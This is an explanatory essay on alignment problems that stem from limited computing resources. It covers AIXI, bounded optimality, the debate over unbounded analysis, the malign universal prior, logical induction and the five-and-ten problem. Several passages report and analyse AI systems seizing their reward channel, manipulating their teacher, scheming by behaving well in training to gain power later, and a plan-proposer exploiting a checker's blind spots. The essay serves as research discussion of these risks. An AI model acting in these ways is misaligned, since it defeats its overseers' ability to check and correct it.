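# Alignment problems that exist only because agents have limited resources

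## Limited agents and the ideal agents they are compared with

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend for them. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, reserve the word "aligned" for smarter-than-human systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals, but current usage covers weaker systems too. Some obstacles to alignment arise because goals are hard to write down, and others because resources are scarce. An AI system has limited time to think, its trainers have limited computation, and the people who check its work can read only part of it. Theorists study these limits by comparing real agents with imaginary agents without them. The standard example is computer chess.

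Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw under correct play. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) described a machine that would determine which. It lists every legal move, then every reply, and continues to the end of every possible game. Every game does end, because the rules stop play after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine then works backward from the final positions to find the right first move. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and a 40-move game gives 10<sup>120</sup>. A computer that examined one variation every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

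Shannon therefore turned to a program that looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. The program picks the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent will try to lower it. Looking three moves ahead for each side still means about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes a move at the same speed. Chess programs have since far surpassed human players, but they examine at most part of the tree and estimate the rest.

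A player that estimates can make a new kind of mistake. Suppose its search stops halfway through an exchange of queens, after White has captured. The formula puts White a queen ahead, although Black will recapture on the next move. The exhaustive player cannot make this error because it scores only finished games. In chess, such a mistake can lose the game. In alignment, the worry is that the shortcuts of a much more capable system could lead it to act on goals that nobody intended.

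A *bounded agent* is an agent with limited computing power, memory, time or data. People and all AI models in use are bounded agents. An *unbounded agent* is an imagined agent that can carry out any well-defined computation without using any resources.

### AIXI, the standard ideal

A chess player knows the rules in advance. For an agent that has to discover how its world works, the usual ideal is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI and its world take turns. In each cycle *k* the agent takes an action *a<sub>k</sub>* and receives an observation *o<sub>k</sub>* and a numerical reward *r<sub>k</sub>*. It aims for the highest total reward up to cycle *m*, when its life ends. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line:

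$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that might be the world, and *U* is a universal computer that runs it. Only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far stay in the sum. Each has weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Simpler worlds therefore get more weight, though every computable world gets some. The square brackets add up the rewards still to come. The alternating max and Σ signs form a search tree much like the one in chess. At each step until the end, AIXI chooses the best action and averages over what the worlds that remain possible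 might send back, whereas the chess machine plans for the opponent's strongest reply.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns a higher expected reward across all computable worlds, weighted as above. But another agent may do better in any particular world.

Nobody can run AIXI, however much computing power they have. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, for the version with an endless future, no ordinary program can even approach AIXI's choices through a series of improving preliminary answers. Part of the difficulty is that establishing that two actions are equally good may take an endless computation. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best avoids this problem. With this change and a revised definition of long-run value, Leike and Hutter obtained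 a version that a program can approach, given enough time.

AIXI also exists outside the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen, presses buttons, and has no reason to think that the game is computing the player. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that such a player can hold every possible game in mind and never has to think about their own brain. A real agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot store a complete model of it, and events in that world can alter or destroy the agent. AIXI cannot represent its own existence, because it is uncomputable and every world in its mixture is computable.

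Theorists have partly fixed this. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, enlarged the mixture to include worlds that contain agents of the same kind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines agents that predict their own actions along with their observations, and so treat themselves as part of the universe they are learning about. Both kinds of agent are still ideals. Wyeth and Hutter admire the enlarged version of AIXI but consider it a serious limitation that the agent is still computationally unbounded. A theory can thus place an agent inside its world and still give it unlimited computing power. This implies that AIXI avoids some problems because it is outside its world, regardless of how fast it computes.

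### Standards for agents with limits

Economics had its own ideal agent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes as having complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to work out which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing it with behavior that fits the information and computing capacity organisms have, an approach now known as bounded rationality. Its best-known rule is satisficing, which means stopping at an option that is good enough. Simon tried something like it on two chess positions. Eight moves by each side allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations, but a player who looks only for clearly won positions could examine fewer than 100. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies the same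 thinking to software agents and proposes judging their decisions by the information, time and resources available at the moment of choice.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian seek a standard that can also guide design. A chess program, they note, may be certain to find the right move but take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to find it. They propose bounded optimality instead. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. The designer then looks for the best program for a given machine rather than the best action in each situation. Some program can always meet this standard by definition, but the standard is modest, since the best program for a small machine will still make mistakes.

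### A test for resource-only problems

A *resource-only problem* is one that would disappear if a named party (the AI, its trainer, or the overseer who judges its work) had unlimited resources. The test is to lift that party's limit on one named resource, keep everything else the same, and see whether the problem remains.

The comparison depends on which party is assumed to have unlimited resources. Shannon noticed that the designer of a chess program could in principle calculate every move it will ever make, but that this would take too long to be practical. An overseer with unlimited time would never be surprised by the program, even though the program would play no better.

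It matters just as much which resource is limited, because computing power does not supply missing observations. Leike and Hutter remark that chess and Go become trivial with infinite computation, while driving a car or predicting the stock market still seems difficult. AIXI begins with almost no knowledge of its surroundings, and Hutter expects that a robot with an AIXI brain and no teacher would run out of battery. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference between the two resources with a box that holds an elaborate machine, which takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. An observer who cannot tell where the ball will come out lacks data if they do not know which machine is in the box, but lacks computation if they have the full blueprint.

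Each of the two resources can partly replace the other. With more computation, an agent can learn more from each observation, and a good simulation can replace some experiments. Conversely, a chess program with a "dictionary" of correct moves for every position would not need to search, though Shannon estimated that the dictionary would need about 10<sup>43</sup> entries.

Goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues a *proxy goal* in new situations, can occur with or without limits on computation. A proxy goal leads to nearly the same behavior as the intended goal in training, but not elsewhere. For example, a delivery robot might learn its job in buildings where every mailroom has a blue door and no other room does. No amount of computation on that experience can separate "go to the mailroom" from "go to the blue door", but a visit to a different building could.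 If a few of the training mailrooms had red doors, the blue-door rule would score slightly below the best possible. A trainer that found the exact optimum would reject the rule, but a trainer with a limited computing budget might settle for it. The robot fails in the same way in both cases, but more computing power would have helped the trainer only when some of the doors were red.

The test has three possible outcomes.

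| When the limit goes, the problem... | Example | Party and resource | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| remains | Specifying what people value | Trainer, computing power | Computation serves an objective and does not provide one |
| remains | Tampering with a reward signal | AI, computing power | A better planner finds more ways to reach the signal |
| disappears | Not knowing what a fully described machine will do | AI, computing power | The agent works out the answer |
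| disappears | Misjudging a chess position in mid-exchange | AI, computing power | The search runs to the end of the game |
| appears | Taking $5 when $10 is on offer | AI, time to search for proofs | A long search turns up a self-fulfilling proof |
| appears | Constant defection in a repeated game of known length | AI players, memory | Unlimited players have no other stable strategy |

The problems that remain without resource limits are easy to see in AIXI, because its reward comes from outside and its formula does not specify what the reward represents. Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents very good at maximizing such a signal would probably seize control of the channel that carries it instead of bringing about whatever the signal was meant to track. Hutter lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the behaviors to investigate, but doubts that AIXI would hack its own reward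 system, since an early death would reduce its long-run reward. Neither view depends on the agent being short of computing power. Soares and Fallenstein also point out that rewarding states of the world instead of signals still requires specifying which parts of the agent's world-model count as the goal, even when the goal is as simple as "make diamond".

Problems that appear only without limits are less intuitive. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent proves this, it will take the $5. The first half is then true, and so is the second, because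 logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. An agent that searches long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5, while one that stops sooner takes the $10. The problem requires not only enough computing power to find the proof but also an agent that reasons about itself as part of its world, which AIXI never does.

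The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma involves no such self-reference. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Russell and Subramanian note that when unbounded players know the number of rounds, defection is the only equilibrium. They cite a theorem by the game theorist Abraham Neyman showing that players with limited memory can sustain an essentially cooperative equilibrium if their number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Some theorists would add the malign universal prior, the possibility that a mixture like AIXI's gives weight to worlds whose inhabitants try to steer its predictions.

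## The argument about assuming unlimited computing power

*Unbounded analysis* means studying a problem by asking how one would solve it with unlimited computing power. Its defenders in alignment research hoped to find out which parts of alignment people do not yet understand at all. They never expected to run the programs they described. Critics answer that the method misses some failures of real systems and predicts others that may never happen.

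### The case for unbounded analysis

In *Unbounded analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly cannot solve it with less. He uses the history of computer chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had a person inside. But he also wrongly believed that no machine could ever play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move dictates the next. Poe lacked the idea of searching a tree of possible moves, so a faster machine would not have helped. Shannon had the idea in 1950, and it still took 47 years and several more insights before a computer beat the world champion.

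Soares (2015), in *MIRI's Approach*, applies the same test to alignment. Suppose a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead to maximize a score received from the environment, brute force would work, because the computer could search through programs as AIXI does without looking inside them. To maximize diamond, it must look inside them and count the carbon atoms in each predicted future. It must also keep recognizing carbon after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program this, even by brute force.

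*Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that a plan should be built around the hard problems. A driver going from New York to Los Angeles chooses the roads first and ignores gas stations, because they are everywhere. In an electric car, the driver would plan the route around charging stations. Computing power and data are growing fast, so Wentworth counts as easy any problem that more of them would solve. The hard problems, in Wentworth's view, are the failures that would remain even with the best possible predictions.

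Yudkowsky adds that exact definitions make arguments easier to settle. When critics argued that AIXI would try to seize its own reward channel, nobody could reply that they had meant something else, because AIXI is defined by an exact formula. Yudkowsky also suggests that agents may become less quirky as they become more capable. Early chess programs made odd moves that reflected their particular algorithms, while modern programs mostly seem to make good moves. Unlike the argument from Poe, this claim is about real systems, so experiments could contradict it.

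### What the argument proves

Wentworth describes the method as problem relaxation: remove a constraint, solve the easier problem, and use the answer as a guide to the original. Let *B* be the set of AI designs that could run on real computers, and let *A* be the set of all designs, including those that need unlimited computing power. Every design in *B* is also in *A*. Therefore

$$\text{no safe design in } A \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no safe design in } B$$

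A solution in *A* does not imply a solution in *B*, because a safe design in *A* might take longer than the age of the universe to make one decision. Resource-only problems have a solution in *A* but no known solution in *B*.

Jacob Cannell, commenting on Soares's post, suggested that more computing power could make alignment harder, because an agent that looks far into the future has to evaluate a vastly more complicated world. Soares replied that one can always leave the extra power unused. The same reply applies to the agent that reasons its way to taking $5 instead of $10, since its designer could stop the proof search early.

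But the reply assumes that the designer controls the extra power. If the AI also becomes unlimited while its overseer does not, the problem is different and may well be harder. It is also difficult to establish that no safe design exists in *A*, since researchers can observe only that nobody has found one. That suggests they lack an idea, as Poe did, but doesn't show where to look for it. Yudkowsky grants that Poe might have discovered search by trying to build a machine that picked legal moves.

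The argument also gives little evidence of how much resource-only problems matter. Soares distinguishes problems that people can solve in principle but not in practice from problems that nobody can solve even in principle. MIRI chose to work on the second kind because it thought the first kind mattered more for building capable AI than for aligning it. Resource-only problems are solvable in principle by definition, so this policy leaves them to ordinary AI research.

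Faster computers will not always be enough. A machine a trillion times faster than the one Shannon imagined would still need more than 10<sup>78</sup> years to choose a perfect first move in chess. Chess programmers got around this with better estimates, which they had to develop because a program that misjudges exchanges loses games. Developers get no such warning when a system learns a proxy goal that doesn't hurt performance in training. Ordinary research is therefore more likely to fix the resource-only problems that hurt performance than those that affect only what a system is trying to do.

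### Two mistakes that Yudkowsky warns against

Assuming unlimited computing power may remove the difficulty a researcher meant to study. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. An unbounded agent could simulate the successor exactly and check everything it would ever do. But an agent that can simulate its successor must be larger than the successor, so this method could never approve a successor as capable as the agent. It also avoids the real question of how to trust a system without predicting each of its actions. Yudkowsky treats a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign of this problem. The remedy is to state exactly what the easy answer left out and require the next answer to include it.

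The other mistake is to give the difficulty a symbol and leave it there. AIXI has a complete formula because nothing it does can affect its own workings. A real robot could drop an anvil on its own head. A theorist might try to cover this by writing

$$\text{value of an action} = \text{value of its effects on the outside world} + R$$

where *R* is the value of everything the action does to the agent's own hardware. Unless the theorist explains how to compute *R*, nobody could program this agent even on an unlimited computer, so it is not an unbounded solution at all. Yudkowsky acknowledges a more general weakness too. Nobody can run the code for an unbounded solution, so some errors that a test would expose go unnoticed.

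### Failures that the assumption can hide

*Robustness to scale*, by the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant, is about whether a safety plan still works when the AI's abilities change. A plan robust to scaling up does not depend on the AI being too weak to get around its restrictions. One way to check this is to imagine that the AI fully maximizes whatever it is optimizing for, which is close to the assumption in unbounded analysis. A plan robust to scaling down does not depend on the AI being highly capable, or at least fails gracefully when the AI is not.

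Garrabrant's example of scaling down is a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts only on those predictions. With perfect predictions, it does nothing that the predicted people would reject, so someone who studied only that version would judge the design safe. If the predictions are imperfect, errors can multiply as the system builds predictions on other predictions, until it is pursuing something close to a random goal. For example, if a plan depends on 100 predicted judgments, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%.

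Garrabrant also considers relative scale. If one part of an AI proposes plans and another looks for flaws in them, making the proposer stronger may lead it to plans that exploit the checker's blind spots. This problem doesn't appear in an analysis that gives both parts unlimited computing power, because it comes from one part being stronger than the other.

One commenter on the post was less worried about scaling down, because developers could test whether a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail. This is a good answer when developers know which component matters and can test it on the situations it will face, but it is less reassuring for errors that are rare or that build up over long chains of reasoning.

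The assumption can also lead researchers to the wrong question. Soares asked how an agent built to make diamonds would keep its goal when its model of the world changed. A commenter on *MIRI's Approach* objected that this question presupposes one true model, which only an agent with unlimited computing power could use. A bounded agent would keep several models at different levels of detail and switch between them, because working everything out from atoms takes too much computation. Its designers would have to make sure that "carbon" refers to the same thing in every model.

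Neural network theory has a more exact example, although there the infinite quantity is the size of the network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes two ways to let the number of neurons in each layer grow without limit. In the first, the weights barely move during training, and the network never changes how it represents its inputs. Theorists can solve this case almost completely, but it leaves out feature learning, one of the main things real networks do. In the second, theorists scale down the final layer more strongly as the network grows, so the weights have to move further and the network does learn features. Researchers can produce the same contrast in a finite network with 200 neurons by changing only a multiplier on its output. When the multiplier is 30, the weights hardly move even though the error falls, but when it is 0.1,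 they grow and line up with the features of the task. Taking a quantity to infinity can therefore be a good guide to real networks, but theorists have to choose the right limit.

The blogger nostalgebraist makes a related point in the discussion of *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). Applied mathematicians often solve a problem without a small effect of size ε and then add the effect back. In many cases the answer shifts only a little. In others, which they call singular, any ε above zero makes the answer qualitatively different. For example, the layer of slowed air next to an aircraft wing is very thin, but an engineer who leaves it out will get the forces on the wing badly wrong. Advocates of unbounded analysis are betting that accounting for limited computing power will usually change their answers only a little.

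### Failures that the assumption may invent

The malign universal prior is the best-known case of a failure that might exist only in theory. The *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior, is the weighting that AIXI uses to make predictions, which favors worlds that short programs can generate. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that beings with their own goals could come to control these predictions. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains how:

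1. A program's weight depends on its length and not on how long it takes to run. A short program that runs for billions of years outweighs a long one that finishes at once.
2. Some short programs generate entire worlds. One candidate is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would specify a world where intelligent beings evolve.
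3. These beings could discover that their world is a short program, and so has a high weight for anyone elsewhere who predicts with the universal prior.
4. They simulate such users and arrange for part of their own world to match what the users observe. Their program then stays in the mixture while less accurate ones drop out.
5. When a user faces an important decision, the beings change the prediction to suit their own goals.

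Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because the plan to cheat arises among the beings it simulates and not from an instruction in the program. These beings may also have an advantage over an honest program, which has to single out one particular observer in a whole universe. They can concentrate on users who give their world a high weight, which Xu guesses multiplies their influence by a million to a billion, and on important decisions, which multiplies it by another thousand. Together these have the same effect as making the program 30 to 40 bits shorter.

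Critics have disputed every step. *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* objects that the beings cannot tell which part of their world the program outputs, so they can only guess where to put their message. Christiano replied in the comments that they could use many places at once, and that a program reading an ordinary camera on Earth also needs an obscure output rule. Nostalgebraist objects that the universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody in a simulated world could use it. The beings could study only people who use a practical substitute, and a practical predictor would favor fast programs over slow simulations of whole worlds. One commenter answered that manipulation does not require a full simulation, just as an expert on a government panel can guess how officials will weigh the advice without simulating the government.

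Cole Wyeth once doubted the argument but later decided that it has no obvious logical flaw. But *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) lists many things the argument requires, including a simple world where life evolves quickly and beings who care a great deal about other universes. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice.

Even if the argument is correct, it does not refute the relaxation argument. Wentworth points out that unlimited computing power allows a designer to use the universal prior but does not require it. If avoiding the prior solves the problem, the problem is easy. The example does show that a failure of one ideal algorithm may not be a failure of capable AI in general. Some of AIXI's behavior depends on an arbitrary part of its definition, the choice of universal computer, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of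 Optimality* describes choices that make AIXI misbehave drastically.

The worry also applies to learners with limited computing power, in a form that does not depend on simulated universes. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post observed that if a learner made the best possible use of its computing power, no hidden agent could predict better than the learner itself. Real learners are less efficient, so their search might find a compact predictor that performs well and has goals of its own.

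Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes a different inference from ideal agents, that trained neural networks will seek reward because AIXI, by definition, maximizes it. In a neural network, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights, strengthening whatever computation led to the rewarded action. A delivery robot that earns reward at the mailroom might come to seek mailrooms, or blue doors like the mailroom's, without seeking reward itself. If the robot never tampers with its reward counter during training, training never reinforces tampering. The best reply is that reward still determines which behavior survives. Once a model understands how people grade it, acting as though it sought a high grade will score better than the intended behavior wherever the graders make mistakes. Turner's argument shows that training does not automatically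 produce reward-seeking, but how often it does is an empirical question.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope challenge another argument, which concludes that training will probably produce an AI that *schemes*, meaning that it behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. The argument is that very many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while few match what its developers intended. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. There are 10<sup>1,000</sup> ways to sort 1,000 new pictures into ten categories, and only one is entirely correct, but trained networks sort new pictures well. We can learn little by counting possibilities unless we know which ones training favors.

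Defenders of the counting argument can count settings of a network's weights instead of behaviors. Many more settings produce simple behavior than complicated behavior, so this approach correctly predicts that networks generalize. Whether it also predicts scheming depends on how simple scheming is for a network to implement, which nobody has determined by counting.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) puts the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme. One reason it gives for hope is that a schemer has to do extra reasoning about its goals and how good behavior serves them, which could hurt its performance in training. This extra reasoning wouldn't hurt an unbounded agent's performance, so an analysis that assumes unlimited computing power leaves out a pressure that favors safety. The pressure could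 be weak, though. If a capable model can decide on its strategy in a few steps and spend the rest of its effort on the task, training will hardly penalize it.

### What each view predicts about real networks

The step from *A* to *B* is a matter of logic, so no experiment can refute it. Defenders of unbounded analysis don't have to claim that current networks resemble AIXI, and Wentworth explicitly does not expect anyone to build such algorithms. The two views differ on which failures will be common and whether extra resources will remove them. The predictions below follow from the arguments above, though few people would make every prediction in either column.

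| Observation | If unbounded analysis is a good guide | If limits or training details matter more |
|---|---|---|
| A trainer uses more computation on the same data and objective | The serious wrong goals remain | Some wrong goals disappear |
| Models become more capable | Their errors increasingly serve a consistent goal | Many errors still vary between attempts |
| Developers weaken one part of a safe design | The design becomes less useful but stays safe | It can begin to act on unintended goals |
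| Two networks train on the same reward but start from different weights | They come to pursue similar goals | They may come to pursue different goals |
| Developers restrict how long a model can reason | Scheming changes little | Scheming becomes less common |

The first two predictions are hard to test because larger models usually train on more data too. If a wrong goal disappears as models grow, it may have come from too little data rather than too little computing power. An experiment has to hold the data fixed to tell which was the cause.

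## Theory: uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply

*Logical uncertainty* means being unsure of a fact that already follows from what one knows, because one has not computed it. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was a famous example for 167 years. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, released a proof consisting of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Lean's users and developers certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026). The proof required no new observations of the world, because the answer already followed from axioms that mathematicians accepted.

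### Why probability theory assumes logical omniscience

Probability theory is the standard tool for handling uncertainty, but it leaves no room for uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply. If *A* implies *B*, then *B* holds in every possible situation where *A* holds, so *P*(*A*) ≤ *P*(*B*). Two sentences that imply each other must therefore have equal probabilities. Suppose *A* is "1 + 1 = 2" and *B* is the Riemann hypothesis. If the Riemann hypothesis is a theorem, both sentences hold in every possible situation, so each implies the other. An agent that obeyed the laws of probability would then have been as sure of the Riemann hypothesis in 1859 as it was that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) makes the same argument about the 87,653rd digit of π. Probability theory thus assumes *logical omniscience*, which means that an agent knows every logical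 consequence of its beliefs.

A common defense of the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and an agent will buy or sell shares at a price equal to the probability it assigns the sentence. The agent has not noticed that sentences *S* and *T* are equivalent, and it prices *S* at $0.50 and *T* at $0.70. A bookie can buy a share of *S* from the agent and sell the agent a share of *T*, and the agent loses $0.20 whether the sentences are true or false.

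| Agent's gain or loss | *S* and *T* both true | *S* and *T* both false |
|---|---|---|
| Sells *S* for $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Buys *T* for $0.70 | +$0.30 | −$0.70 |
| Total | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The bookie doesn't need to know whether *S* is true, only that it is equivalent to *T*. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with pointing out that a bookie who knows one logical fact the agent doesn't can run a Dutch book, so only a logically omniscient agent is completely safe. Bounded agents can't be logically omniscient, so they need a weaker standard.

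### A correct goal that an agent cannot evaluate

Logical uncertainty matters for alignment because an agent may have the right goal written down and be unable to compute what satisfies it. Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to install a software update only if the new code can never send patient records outside the hospital. The instruction is exactly what the hospital wants, and the agent has the complete code, which settles the question. But even a program that reads only 32 bytes has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible inputs, so the agent cannot try them all. Unless it finds a proof, it has to act on an estimate. (Researchers who want to know how a neural network behaves on inputs they cannot test need estimates of the same kind.)

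If the estimate is wrong, the agent leaks records just as an agent indifferent to privacy would. Inspecting its goal would reveal nothing wrong, because it never learned a proxy goal. Whoever wrote the update may, like the bookie, know something about the code that the agent has not worked out. With unlimited computing power, the agent would check every input, so this problem exists only because its resources are limited.

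### Learning from one proof at a time

One repair is to let the agent be unsure of theorems and update its probabilities by Bayes' rule with each new proof. Abram Demski showed that someone can still raise and lower such an agent's probabilities forever while telling it only the truth.

Suppose the agent gives sentence *A* a probability of 1/2. The troll, as Demski calls this person, picks a theorem *B* that the agent does not recognize as a theorem. The agent also gives *B* a probability of 1/2 and sees no connection between it and *A*. The troll then proves "if *A*, then *B*", which eliminates the case where *A* is true and *B* is false. Of the three equally likely cases that remain, *A* is true in only one, so its probability falls to 1/3. Next the troll takes another unrecognized theorem, *C*, and proves "if *A* is false, then *C*". This eliminates half of the cases where *A* is false,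 and the probability of *A* returns to 1/2. By repeating one kind of proof, the troll can drive the probability as close to 0 or 1 as they like. No program can recognize every theorem in advance, so the troll can always find another one to use.

The "untrollable mathematician" problem was to find a Bayesian agent that cannot be steered in this way. Sam Eisenstat solved it with an agent that assumes the sentences it hears are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, leaving out any that contradict earlier ones. If *A* has a 1% chance of coming up on each draw, its probability cannot fall below 1% unless earlier sentences rule it out. The same is true of its negation, and the agent's beliefs eventually settle. These beliefs may still be poor, because the draws are independent apart from avoiding contradictions, so an agent that has heard a thousand similar theorems has no reason to expect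 the next one.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and four coauthors at MIRI looked for a standard that would also make an agent learn patterns. They kept the idea of a Dutch book but limited the bookies:

1. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Every day the agent sets prices at which it will buy or sell. These are its probabilities.
2. A theorem prover runs in the background and adds a few proved sentences each day. It is slow, so most of what it will eventually prove is still open.
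3. Traders are programs that read the prices and place orders. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
4. What a trader's holdings are worth depends on how the open sentences turn out. A trader *exploits* the agent if, over time, the highest possible value grows without limit while the lowest never drops below some fixed loss.
5. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

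Pricing *S* at 0.50 and *T* at 0.70 once does not break this rule, because a trader gains only $0.20. But if an efficient program could find a new pair like this every day, it would gain $0.20 a day forever. A logical inductor must therefore learn to close such gaps.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this standard with any theorem prover. Each day their algorithm simulates a growing list of traders, gives each a limited budget and adds up their orders. It searches for prices at which the combined order can gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*, whether the undecided sentences turn out to be true or false. Such prices exist because the rules require traders' orders to vary continuously with prices. The combined gain over all time is therefore at most $1. Since no trader can lose more than its budget, none can gain without limit at the others' expense.

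The criterion alone implies that the price of each sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 0.40 and 0.60, a trader could gain $0.20 on every swing by buying low and selling high, so the price has to settle. This is true whatever order the proofs arrive in, so a troll cannot keep the price moving. The criterion also implies that prices become coherent in the limit. Equivalent sentences get equal prices, theorems go to 1, and sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute settle strictly between 0 and 1.

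Coherence in the limit is not much help to an agent that has to act today. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two claims about a slow program, that it outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1. An agent could assign both claims probability 1 until the program finished and still be coherent in the limit. More usefully, a logical inductor can learn to expect theorems to be true before they are proved. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, one for each day, then the probability the inductor gives the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1, even if the proof will take far longer to arrive. For example, if a program always outputs an even number but needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> days to process input *n*, the inductor learns to expect an even output long before it could check. Where it can find no pattern, it learns frequencies, so if late digits of π are hard to predict, it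 gives each about a 10% chance of being a 7. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

The theory does not provide a usable method. "Logical Induction" acknowledges that its algorithm uses resources inefficiently and does not decide what to think about, and that its bounds on how fast the algorithm learns are poor. The theory describes agents that have limited time each day but an unlimited number of days. The paper proves that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. An agent could therefore give the Riemann hypothesis a probability of 1% for a million years after seeing the proof and still qualify. This means that nobody could confirm that an AI system meets the criterion by watching it for any fixed period.

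### Choosing when the agent can predict its own choice

An agent also has to turn its beliefs into decisions, and here knowing too much can be a problem. In the *five-and-ten problem*, the agent described earlier takes $5 instead of $10 because it finds a self-fulfilling proof that taking the $10 would bring nothing. Probabilities do not remove the difficulty. Suppose the agent compares the bills by asking how likely each payoff is, given each choice:

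$$P(\text{gets \$10} \mid \text{takes \$10}) = \frac{P(\text{gets \$10 and takes \$10})}{P(\text{takes \$10})}$$

If the agent has already worked out that it will take the $5, the right-hand side is zero divided by zero. Any opinion about the $10 is then consistent with what it knows, including the opinion that makes it take the $5.

An agent that is logically uncertain about its own choice avoids dividing by zero, but its estimate of what it would get by taking the $10 can still be wrong. A trader with a better estimate could bet on what happens if the agent takes the $10, but the bet is cancelled each time the agent takes the $5. Once the agent has almost stopped taking the $10, too few bets may be settled to correct the mistake. This is one reason logical induction does not lead directly to a theory of decisions. The agent could occasionally choose at random, so that some bets are always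 settled. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do not think a theory of rationality should require such randomization.

In an even sharper case they describe, option *a*<sub>0</sub> pays 1/2 for certain, and option *a*<sub>1</sub> pays 1 if the agent's program chooses *a*<sub>0</sub> on this problem and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent knows which option it will choose, but whichever it is, the other is worth more. So no agent can both know the value of each option and pick the better one. More computing power cannot fix this, since the contradiction comes from assuming that the agent has already computed everything.

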